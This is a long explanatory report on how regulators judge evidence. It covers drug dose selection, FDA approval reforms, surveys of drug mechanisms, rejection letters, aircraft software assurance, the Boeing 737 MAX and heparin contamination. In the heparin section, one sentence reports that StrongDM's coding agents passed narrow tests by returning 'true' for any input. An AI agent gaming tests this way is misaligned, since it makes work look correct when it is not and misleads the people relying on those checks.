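Suppose rats tolerate 50 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. Small animals tend to clear drugs faster for their weight, so a toxicologist divides the rat dose by 6.2, a factor based on body surface area. This gives an equivalent human dose of about 8.1 mg/kg. The toxicologist then divides by 10, in case people are more sensitive than rats, to get a starting dose of about 0.8 mg/kg, or 48 mg for someone who weighs 60 kg.

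The company repeats the calculation for its second species. If dogs tolerate only 10 mg/kg, dividing by their conversion factor of 1.8 gives an equivalent human dose of 5.6 mg/kg. This is lower than the rat figure, so the company would normally limit the first dose in volunteers to a tenth of it, or about 0.56 mg/kg.

The method needs almost no knowledge of how the drug works. It assumes that any serious harm would have shown up in the animals, which is a poor assumption for an antibody that barely affects them. For such drugs, scientists can estimate the smallest dose that should have any biological effect in people, called the *minimum anticipated biological effect level*, and start with that dose. Regulators adopted this approach after a 2006 trial of the antibody TGN1412, which a later section describes.

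Suppose an antibody acts on immune cells, and half its target receptors are occupied when blood plasma contains 0.15 mg of it per litre. At a concentration C, the fraction of occupied receptors is roughly C/(C + 0.15). If scientists want no more than a tenth occupied at first, C can be at most about 0.017 mg per litre. An adult has about three litres of plasma, so the first dose would be about 0.05 mg.

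If the company had instead relied on rats that tolerated 50 mg/kg, it would have given the volunteer 48 mg, nearly a thousand times as much, which would have filled about 99% of the receptors. For some immune drugs, filling even 10% may be too much, and the choice of how many to fill depends on what scientists know about the target.

*FIH dose selection beyond MABEL*, from HESI, a scientific institute that works on drug safety, warns that very low starting doses can prolong early trials and leave participants with too little drug to help them. In the example, investigators who tripled the dose at each step would need about seven increases to reach 48 mg. If the trial enrolled people with advanced cancer, those in the early groups would have little chance of benefiting.

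In June 2026 the agency published draft guidance on estimating this dose with computer models of the relevant biology, FDA's *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology (QSP)-Based Dose Selection for Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level* (2026). FDA (2026) presents the draft as part of a move away from choosing first doses by animal toxicology. RAPS's *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach* reports a complaint from PhRMA, the drug companies' trade group, that some of the recommended checks on a model aren't feasible for the first drug of its kind. This seems a serious difficulty, because the first dose is hardest to choose from experience when a drug acts in a new way.

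### How a known mechanism can reduce the number of trials

For decades the FDA generally took "substantial evidence" to mean two controlled trials. In 1997 Congress made clear that one trial could be enough if other evidence confirmed it. The FDA has since noted that its 1998 guidance included cases where convincing evidence of how the drug worked provided that confirmation. So evidence of mechanism could count towards approval long before the recent reforms, although applicants did not have to supply it.

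In February 2026 two senior FDA officials, the commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, who headed the centre for biologics, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) calculate that requiring a second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert drug from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. They argue that this protection mattered more when companies knew little about the substances they tested, whereas companies now work hard to establish a drug's mechanism and can check whether the drug changes the intended process in the body. The FDA may still ask for more trials where a mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific".

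The main example is imatinib, which blocks the abnormal protein that drives a type of leukaemia. The FDA approved it in 2001 because patients' blood counts improved. Deaths from the disease later fell so sharply that the change is visible in national statistics.

The FDA's June draft gives mechanism a smaller role than Prasad and Makary's article, which lists "mechanistic science" as one possible form of confirmatory evidence. In the draft, the FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Knowledge of mechanism helps reviewers decide whether the two diseases are similar enough. A company with only early-phase evidence, which may include evidence about mechanism, will generally need a single trial that is highly persuasive by itself. AMR.Solutions' *FDA substantial effectiveness guidance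 and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper* (2026) gives 22 September 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft.

The draft also explains why an unknown mechanism might call for stricter statistics. In a typical trial, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. If scientists understand neither the disease nor the drug well, a larger share of the drugs they test will probably be useless, so a larger share of the successful trials will be flukes.

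The table below gives the chance that a drug which passed its trial is useless, assuming that trials detect 90% of the drugs that work.

| Chance beforehand that the drug works | After one trial at the usual 2.5% threshold | After one trial at a 0.1% threshold | After two trials at the usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 35% | 2% | 1% |

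Littlewood and Rushby applied the same reasoning to software, where design evidence set the prior probability and testing updated it. A company with a well-supported mechanism can ask reviewers to start near the top row. Approval is still possible without one, but the company may need a second trial or a much clearer result from the first.

### When nobody can run an ordinary trial

In a few situations, regulators do expect an explanation of why a product should help, such as when it treats poisoning by nerve gas or radiation. Researchers can't expose volunteers to either, so the FDA's Animal Rule allows the agency to accept evidence of effectiveness from animals instead. The company then has to show, among other things, that scientists understand reasonably well how the poison or radiation causes harm and how the product prevents it.

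A treatment designed for one patient raises a similar problem. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby a gene-editing drug made to correct his particular mutation, which kept his liver from properly clearing ammonia from his blood. Nobody could have assigned hundreds of babies with that mutation to treatment or placebo.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) reports that the agency issued draft guidance for such individualised therapies on 23 February 2026. When FDA officials outlined the approach a few months earlier, they said developers should identify the specific abnormality behind the disease and aim the treatment at it. Developers should also know how the disease normally progresses, confirm that the treatment reached and changed its target, and show that the patient improved.

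Knowledge of how the disease normally progresses substitutes for a control group. If children with a certain mutation always get worse, one child's lasting recovery is strong evidence that the treatment works, especially if a test shows that it corrected the gene. If some children recover without treatment, the same recovery is much weaker evidence, even if the treatment corrected the gene.

Understanding a drug's mechanism can make its benefit more believable, but it doesn't reveal side effects too rare to appear in a handful of patients. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, warned in April that safety data on these drugs may be limited at the time of approval, and advised companies to plan early for collecting more. McGuireWoods (2026) describes FDA draft guidance that would let developers reuse knowledge from earlier genome-editing work if they can justify applying it to the new therapy.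 A shared delivery particle, for instance, might cause the same side effects each time, while a new edit could alter the wrong gene in a way that earlier edits did not.

London argued that a trial can make up for not having an explanation of how a drug works. In these cases, such an explanation partly substitutes for a trial. Regulators seem willing to accept either in place of the other, but they don't accept a product that has neither.

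### Replacing animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with antibodies. The agency aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. Companies would rely more on human cells, small devices that imitate human organs, computer models and existing data on similar drugs.

The FDA said in April 2026 that it had met the plan's first-year goals, according to Xtalks' *New FDA Guidance Could Reduce Animal Testing for Some Cancer Drugs* (2026). A month earlier, it had issued draft guidance on how developers can show that the newer methods are reliable. Another draft covers biological cancer drugs, with comments due by 30 July (FDA, 2026).

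According to Pharma Now (2026), a trade publication, the cancer draft would let a company skip animal tests entirely if the drug neither binds its target nor has any activity in animals. In other cases, the company could test in one rodent species instead of the usual two species, and a written assessment of the evidence could replace a three-month study in monkeys. According to Xtalks, rodent studies may be enough for a toxic drug attached to an antibody if the toxic part is already familiar from approved medicines.

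This plan relies more on understanding the design than the system it would replace does. A traditional animal study is in some ways a black-box test. Researchers give the drug to a whole animal and examine dozens of organs, so they may find damage that nobody expected. A device containing human liver cells can show that a drug poisons those cells, but it would probably miss an injury that begins in the immune system, so someone has to know which routes to harm the new tests cover. Animal studies also miss many human reactions, so the new tests can be an improvement without being perfect, but they must still catch the harms that animal studies used to catch.

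### Does reasoning from mechanisms mislead?

People who distrust mechanistic arguments have plenty of evidence besides London's count of failed drugs. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol, as its designers intended, and many cardiologists expected it to prevent heart attacks. Its maker ended development in 2006 because more patients died in the group taking it. In the CAST trial (described in a later section), heart drugs corrected the symptom they targeted but increased deaths.

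A simple calculation suggests why this happens. Suppose a drug must trigger five steps in the body to help a patient, and scientists are 80% sure of each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A scientist who examined each step separately could easily be too confident that the drug will work. Even if all five steps happen, the drug may cause harm elsewhere in the body, as torcetrapib did by raising blood pressure.

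Critics have made related objections to the FDA's recent changes. Jeff Allen, head of Friends of Cancer Research, says in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* that two independent trials increase confidence, especially before a very large population takes the drug. Marks (2022) argues in *Automating FDA Regulation* that surrogate endpoints and computer simulations have lowered the standards for safety and efficacy. He cites the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 on surrogate evidence against the advice of its expert committee. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, accept that laboratory data can replace some trials of biosimilars, but insist on a real trial for a new Alzheimer's drug whose mechanism looks convincing only in a model.

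Prasad and Makary reply that two badly designed trials can mislead as well as one, and that reviewers will be able to examine a single trial more closely. They also point out that the FDA approved ineffective and unsafe drugs under the two-trial default. These points are fair, but they don't address the risk that reviewers will be overconfident about a drug's mechanism. If reviewers believe that a drug has a 50% chance of working when drugs like it have a 5% chance, they will expect about 3% of the drugs that pass one ordinary trial to be useless, but the true figure will be about 35%. Imatinib doesn't settle the matter either, since it is famous for having a mechanism that turned out to be right. The June draft's preference for confirmation from other trials looks wiser than the article's broader confidence in biology.

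The critics' case is weaker about harm. Scientists have to be right about the whole chain of events to predict a benefit, but they can raise a useful warning after finding just one dangerous link. If they find that a drug blocks the hERG channel, they can measure its effect on volunteers' hearts before exposing thousands of people. If the warning is wrong, the company has lost money and patients may have lost a useful medicine, but this is usually less serious than an unexpected series of deaths.

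Finding no warning is much less informative than finding one. Toxicologists can look only for ways of causing harm that somebody has thought of. Rare liver injuries still surprise them, partly because these injuries can depend on a patient's immune system. Companies therefore still need safety data from trials, and doctors need to report harms after approval.

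## What approval records and effectiveness studies show

The law lets a company sell a drug without knowing how it helps patients, and aviation authorities rely on software procedures that nobody has fully justified. Surveys of approved drugs show roughly how often companies lack an explanation. It is harder to tell whether the aviation procedures work, because many other precautions also affect the accident record.

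### How many drugs have no known mechanism

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, called the drug's *target*. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (2012), Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues started from a claim that 7% of approved drugs had no known target and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism of action. They used computational chemistry to predict the missing targets, then searched the literature and found that other scientists had already identified most of them. That left only 13 approved drugs with unknown targets. Most of the 7% had apparently been counted because of gaps in the databases.

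*A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) lists 1,669 drugs and reports targets for 1,578, leaving roughly 5% without one. The curators read the mechanism section of each drug's label and turned to the scientific literature if the label was unclear. When sources disagreed, they chose the most plausible account. They left the target blank only if they found nothing conclusive, so stricter curators would have left more blanks.

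A drug without a target can still be well understood. An antacid, for example, neutralises stomach acid chemically, without needing to attach to a protein. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL*, which describes one of the databases Santos and colleagues used, explains that curators write a short description such as "laxative" for drugs that don't act through a molecular target.

The opposite mistake, counting a drug as understood when it isn't, matters more for London's argument. The SSRI antidepressants have a well-established target, so a survey of targets would count them as understood, even though the later steps that relieve depression are unclear. Santos and colleagues likewise assigned antipsychotics one dopamine receptor and sometimes a serotonin receptor, but these drugs also bind strongly to several other receptors, and nobody has shown whether those contribute to the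 benefit. The 18% figure comes closer to measuring this kind of ignorance, although "well-defined" is a vague standard. None of these surveys counts the drugs for which scientists know the target but can't explain the later steps.

The surveys also describe what scientists know now. Aspirin, once a standard example of an unexplained drug, now has a known target. The share of drugs that were unexplained when they first went on sale is therefore presumably higher than the share unexplained today.

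Finally, the surveys give a rarely used drug the same weight as one that millions of people take. The chemist Derek Lowe points out that metformin, a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes, went through its trials, its FDA review and its entire time under patent without anyone knowing how it worked, and that scientists still disagree about its mechanism. Drugs like metformin could make up a much larger share of prescriptions than of the drugs surveyed.

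Regulators have therefore approved some important medicines that nobody can explain. For a typical drug, though, scientists know something about how it acts, since they can usually name its target.

### Why the FDA turns drugs down

If the FDA won't approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* that lists the problems. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin, Yasinskaya and FDA colleagues, 2014) used these letters and internal reviews to study 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them on first submission and nearly three-quarters in the end.

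Of the 151 drugs that failed at first, 48 had problems with efficacy, 39 with safety, and 41 with both. Many companies had run inadequate trials. In 24 cases the FDA was unsure which dose patients should take, and in 20 the trial had measured something that didn't reflect a meaningful benefit. Another 20 drugs beat a placebo but did worse than existing treatments. The remaining 23 of the 151 had satisfactory safety and efficacy, and 19 of these had manufacturing problems, such as incomplete stability data or a failed factory inspection.

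The reasons that Sacks and colleagues discuss don't include a company's inability to explain how its drug helped. But some companies had failed to address a theoretical risk that reviewers inferred from animal studies or from the drug's structure or mechanism. *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026), by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, cites a count in which such concerns appeared in 7% of the first letters. The FDA's decisions therefore seem to follow its rules, which require much more knowledge of how a drug might harm people than of how it helps them.

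In July 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters in bulk, and they appeared to show a different pattern. *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (Pharma Manufacturing, 2025) found quality or manufacturing issues in 150 of the first 202 letters. However, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that all of these letters concerned products the agency later approved. The batch may therefore overrepresent manufacturing problems, which a company can usually fix more easily than a drug that doesn't work.

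In September the agency released 89 more letters. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), these were the first it had published about pending applications or products it had not since approved. The FDA Group, a consultancy, found that facility problems were the most common in these letters too. The table separates problems at a factory from problems with the product itself. Percentages in the last two rows add up to more than 100% because one letter can raise several problems.

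| Analysis | Letters | Facility | Product quality | Safety, efficacy or other clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks and colleagues | 151 first refusals of new drugs, 2000–2012 | 13% for facility and product quality together, counted only if safety and efficacy were satisfactory | (see left) | 85% |
| Outside coding cited by IntuitionLabs | 284 letters from the July 2025 release | 58% | 43% | 28% |
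| The FDA Group | 89 letters from the September 2025 release | 56% | 47% | 33% |

The two recent batches look alike, so the choice of later-approved products probably doesn't explain most of the difference from Sacks and colleagues' results, though it may explain some. The consulting firm RSM, which has reviewed 300 letters, says the reasons differ notably between products that later won approval and those that have not.

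Some of the difference comes from how the problems were counted. If a drug had failed its trial and its factory had also failed inspection, Sacks and colleagues recorded only the clinical problem. Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers studied a separate set of letters, also about new drugs, and recorded every problem. Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) reports that 87% of these letters raised a safety or efficacy problem. But according to RAPS, the letters contained 687 criticisms, of which 191 concerned efficacy and 150 concerned safety, so about half concerned something else.

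The choice of products probably matters more. Sacks and colleagues studied only molecules never before sold in the United States, and left out biologics, generics, new uses of existing drugs, and applications that companies withdrew before a decision. The published letters include biologics and new versions of old drugs. A company that makes a biosimilar or puts a familiar medicine into an injector pen starts with good evidence that the drug works, so most of what can still go wrong is in manufacturing. Citeline's *Facility Deficiencies Drive Rising CRL Rates For CDER Biologics* also reports that facility issues were the fastest-growing factor in the recent rise in letters about biologics, partly because many companies share contract factories.

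European refusals look more like the older American ones. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* covers decisions by the European Medicines Agency's drug committee (CHMP) from 2021 to 2025. It reports that every refusal involved clinical concerns and some also involved quality problems. Quality problems were more common among applications that companies withdrew before the committee gave its opinion.

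Not every FDA letter about manufacturing problems shows that the agency requires companies to understand their products. A company can understand its drug perfectly and still hire a factory with poor hygiene. The FDA delayed approval of Novartis's cholesterol drug inclisiran because inspectors found what the agency called "objectionable conditions" at a plant, which is little evidence of whether anyone understood the molecule.

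Other letters do concern knowledge of the product. Gilead wanted to sell its HIV drug lenacapavir as an injection in glass vials. The solution was highly alkaline, and the FDA pointed out that such solutions generally damage glass and that glass particles had turned up in clinical trial batches. It refused approval until Gilead could show that the drug and its container were compatible. Eli Lilly received a letter about its eczema drug lebrikizumab because reviewers couldn't tell whether the commercial version would perform like the one patients had taken in the trials. In both cases the FDA asked for evidence about composition that a successful trial could not provide.

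It is hard to say how many letters are of this kind. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reports that the FDA blacked out large parts of many of them to protect trade secrets, and manufacturing details are among the secrets companies most want to keep.

### Does a good rationale predict a good drug?

Companies seldom pay for a clinical trial without some reason to expect a benefit. Yet Sacks and colleagues cite an estimate that only one in six drugs that enter trials wins FDA approval, and London puts the figure at one in ten. Sacks and colleagues add that companies are often confident by the time they start the last and largest trials. Among drugs that the FDA first turned down over efficacy alone, 31% later won approval, compared with 62% of those turned down over safety alone.

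Scientists misunderstand the biology less often than these failure rates suggest. A drug can act exactly as its designers intended and still work less well than an older treatment, like the 20 that beat a placebo but did not do well enough. It can also fail because the company chose the wrong dose or ran out of money.

Still, knowing a drug's target doesn't guarantee that the drug will work. About 95% of approved drugs have a known target, but that figure alone doesn't show that knowing the target helps, because the share could be just as high among failed drugs.

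How companies discovered past drugs gives a better hint. In *phenotypic screening*, chemists try many compounds on cells or animals and keep those that produce the effect they want, without choosing a target in advance. Of the first-of-their-kind small-molecule drugs approved in the United States between 1999 and 2008, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from work that began with a target. Of the later drugs that followed an established approach, 30 came from phenotypic screening and 83 from work on a target.

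These figures don't include failures, so they can't show the success rate of either method. But they fit the idea that a target is a much better guide once an earlier drug has shown that acting on it helps patients. Some of the understanding that companies use to design drugs comes from earlier trials.

Drugs whose targets have a genetic link to the disease in people also seem to reach approval roughly twice as often as others. If this raised a drug's chance from one in six to one in three, it would be very valuable to a company deciding what to develop, but two out of three such drugs would still fail. So London was right that a persuasive rationale can't replace a trial.

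### Has design assurance made aircraft software safer?

Rushby (2017) writes in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that nobody has traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development. He says that DO-178C and similar guidelines seem to be effective, but that "we do not have a good understanding of why they are effective".

The record Rushby describes leaves out some failures in which software played a part. He acknowledges that flawed requirements have contributed to some incidents, but attributes those to a different set of guidelines. The line between a flawed requirement and a mistake by the software team can be unclear. In the earlier trim example, the programmers decided that five sensor disagreements should stop the motor. If five turned out to be too many, investigators could classify the error as either one.

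A clean record also can't rule out rare faults. Suppose 50 critical programs have each run on 10 million flights without causing a crash. If every program had a fault that caused a crash once in 100 million flights, we would expect about five crashes, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. If only one program in ten had such a fault, the chance of seeing none would be about 62%. The record would be strong evidence that not every program has such a fault, but very weak evidence that none does.

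Rushby reports that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights. If software had caused no crash in that time, the 3/T bound would put the rate of such crashes below about one in 20 million flights, or one in 40 million hours if each flight lasted two hours. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion hours would take about 25 times as much flying without such a crash. The bound also assumes that the software and the way airlines used it stayed the same, but both changed.

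Even a perfect record wouldn't show that DO-178C was responsible. The companies that follow it also employ experienced engineers, make cautious changes to proven designs, and install backups so that a single failure won't bring down the aircraft. To isolate the standard's effect, researchers would need to compare these companies with airliner manufacturers that do all of this without following the standard, and no such manufacturers exist.

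Comparing crashes caused by software at the standard's levels A and D wouldn't be fair either. A level D program would cause few crashes even if programmers wrote it carelessly, because its failure has only minor effects.

A drug company would deal with this problem by randomly assigning patients to treatments. No regulator would allow a similar experiment in which manufacturers built half of their airliners without following the standard, and serious accidents are so rare that it might take decades to produce a result.

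Rushby offers what he believes is the first plausible statistical explanation of why aircraft certification has succeeded. Suppose design assurance makes an assessor 90% confident that a new type of aircraft has no critical faults. If manufacturers introduce ten such types, about one will probably have a critical fault, so something else has to keep it from causing a disaster. Rushby's explanation relies partly on service experience, the step-by-step build-up of failure-free flying described earlier.

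Rushby also relies on how the industry responds to problems. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA orders repairs or grounds the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of battery problems. He cites a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. If he is right, design assurance makes aircraft reasonably safe at the start, and reporting and repair provide much of the safety after that.

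Evidence is also scarce outside aviation. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council found little good evidence about how often software fails, how well different development methods work, or whether certification helps. It recommended that developers state exactly what they claim about a system and give evidence for each claim, instead of just showing that they followed a respected process.

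DO-178C may still contribute to safety. The accident record is good evidence that the combination of design rules, skilled people, backups and repairs has worked, but nobody can tell from that record how much any one part contributes. A manufacturer that dropped the design work and kept the tests would therefore be relying on a combination that the industry hasn't tried.

The record may also be a poor guide to new kinds of aircraft. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explains that early safety rules grew out of accidents, as investigators found the causes and the industry adopted practices to prevent a recurrence. He thinks this works well for familiar designs, such as those covered by building codes, but does little to anticipate new kinds of failure. DO-178C still depends partly on such experience, so Rushby doubts how far its history applies to aircraft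 that use new methods of checking software or exchange much more data with air traffic control.

### What an approved file can prove

An approval shows that reviewers accepted a company's documents. Those documents, like trace links, may be complete even if no one at the company understands the product. For example, a consultant could have copied the section on impurities from an earlier application.

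Refusals provide somewhat better evidence, because a good refusal letter shows a reviewer using knowledge of the product. The FDA reviewers who objected to lenacapavir's vials, for example, knew how alkaline solutions affect glass. But refusals can also mislead, because a company that submits incomplete stability data may not know how its drug breaks down, or may know this well but have run out of time to finish the study.

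Companies' press releases leave out most of the FDA's reasons for refusing a drug. RAPS reports that Lurie and his colleagues compared the releases with the FDA's letters and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 criticisms in the letters. Outsiders know even less about how aircraft approvals go wrong, since the FAA publishes no similar collection of refusals. To find out whether engineers understood a design, someone would have to question them about situations their documents don't cover.

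## Failures in which design knowledge was missing or wrong

After a serious failure, investigators can question the people who made the product about its design, read internal emails and rerun the tests. Their reports describe products that passed the required tests and then harmed people because somebody did not know, or did not pass on, a fact about the design. They also describe treatments that worked as doctors intended and still killed patients.

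### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has different engines from earlier 737s and handles differently in some manoeuvres. To satisfy the handling rules, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too steep. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

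After two crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight control system. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after flight tests showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall there. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so the new version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit.

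Boeing did not redo its safety analysis after adding low-speed values to the software requirements, because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. It had studied the effects of failures using Revision C of the requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of anything after Revision C.

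The analysis also depended on Boeing's assumption that if MCAS activated by mistake, a pilot would take one second to notice and three to respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot could easily correct. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The review team found no studies supporting it, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

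Boeing had contrary evidence. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS command in a simulator in 2012, and found the result "catastrophic". The final version of MCAS could move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees within ten seconds. Boeing cited the test result repeatedly in internal documents but never reported it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

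Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS as a major failure in normal flight and as a hazardous one in more extreme manoeuvres. The hazardous category allows about one failure in ten million hours. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied MCAS's failure rate by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in such conditions. MCAS itself therefore needed to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The review team objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not a standard way to meet the safety rule.

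If Boeing had classified a false activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules do not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. At least two employees noticed the problem. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another employee asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

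On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots repeatedly countered it, but the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

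Boeing assumed that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would restore the trim after each. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and did not fit a classification of "major" (quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". Boeing had spread the information over many documents and given it to FAA groups that had little contact with each other. FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how MCAS was built, which signals it used, or how far it could move the stabiliser. FAA pilots who flew the aircraft knew about the low-speed version. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played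 down MCAS* quotes a finding that the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know MCAS had been made more powerful when he recommended letting Boeing oversee its approval.

Some of this was deliberate. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older function called Speed Trim. On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the low-speed version. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an official who had not heard about the redesign agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot had heard about the redesign.

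The FAA also had few people to check Boeing's work. Its Boeing oversight office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the part of Boeing that certified designs on the agency's behalf. The review team believed that Boeing would probably have had to make MCAS safer if FAA specialists had been more involved. The specialists would likely have questioned MCAS's unusual use of the stabiliser, and might then have seen that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

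Someone who prefers tests to design review could fairly point out that the MAX's design documents did not ensure that anyone understood the whole system. Boeing and the FAA produced thousands of pages about the design, and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that both had followed the established certification process. But the review team found that Boeing could not trace all its requirements, and that it recorded assumptions about pilots on separate sheets with no visible link to the requirements that depended on them. An engineer changing the low-speed values might not have seen that the change undermined an assumption about reaction times.

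More routine flying would probably not have revealed the problem, because MCAS caused no trouble when the sensor worked. Engineers could have found it in a simulator by feeding in a false angle-of-attack reading, adding the alarms it would set off, and letting MCAS activate repeatedly. But they would first have had to realise that one faulty sensor could produce this combination.

### The 2020 reform

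Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required changes to MCAS. The safety issues the FAA (2022) listed included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and the amount of trim it could apply. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose.

In December 2020, Congress responded to a failure of design review by requiring more knowledge of the design and making companies share it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including what the system is for and how it can fail. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will respond before it lets a company approve certain critical features itself.

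The agency has carried out much of the reform, including a 2024 rule that requires aircraft manufacturers to run formal safety management systems. But in June 2026 the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open. One concerns the Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old aircraft partly under old regulations. Some regulations that applied to the MAX dated from 1967. The rule requires engineers to assess the changed parts and the areas they affect, but the review team wanted them to assess how each change would affect the whole aircraft.

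New rules also depend on tests being run honestly. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Boeing was then trying to return the MAX to service, and the crashes had already shown how much those reaction times mattered.

### Heparin: an adulterant that passed the standard assay

Hospitals use large amounts of heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, in dialysis and heart surgery. In late 2007 and early 2008, patients in the United States and Germany suddenly had severe reactions to it. Their blood pressure fell, and some struggled to breathe. The FDA received dozens of reports of deaths but could not tell how many the drug had caused.

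The suspect batches had passed the standard tests. The official test of strength measured how well a sample slowed the clotting of sheep plasma. Any substance that slowed clotting could contribute to the result, so a batch could pass even if part of it was not heparin.

In *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate is a major contaminant in Heparin*, Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues (2008) compared the molecules in normal heparin with those in batches linked to the reactions. They used nuclear magnetic resonance and other methods based on different physical principles. The suspect batches contained chondroitin sulfate, a chain of sugars found in cartilage, with an unusual number of sulfate groups attached. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a cheap joint supplement. The extra sulfate made the contaminant behave enough like heparin to slow clotting.

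Researchers then tested suspect and normal batches without knowing which were which. They found that the contaminant set off reactions in human plasma that produce bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. This explained how the contaminant could cause the patients' symptoms. Blood pressure also dropped in pigs given the contaminant.

The contaminated ingredient came from China, and the FDA suspected that someone had added the cheaper substance on purpose, although it never established who. If so, the adulterator probably knew which test the product had to pass. A clotting test measures one effect of a sample, and a substitute can be made to produce the same effect. StrongDM's coding agents exploited a similar weakness when they passed narrow tests by returning "true" whatever the input. Heparin's whole structure is much harder to imitate. A chemist who compares a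 sample's magnetic resonance spectrum with that of pure heparin can see an unexpected signal without having guessed what the impurity would be.

The FDA had also let the drug's maker use the Chinese plant without inspecting it, after confusing the plant with one with a similar name. In 2008, the US Pharmacopeia, which sets American drug standards, added structural tests for heparin, and it later replaced the sheep-plasma test with a more specific one. A 2012 law made clear that good manufacturing practice includes controlling the risks from suppliers' raw materials.

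### Valsartan: a carcinogen that nobody was looking for

Valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, seems to have been contaminated by accident. In 2011 the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai changed how it made the active ingredient. According to the FDA's later warning letter, it wanted to increase its yield and cut its costs. The new process made the right molecule, and batches met their specification for years.

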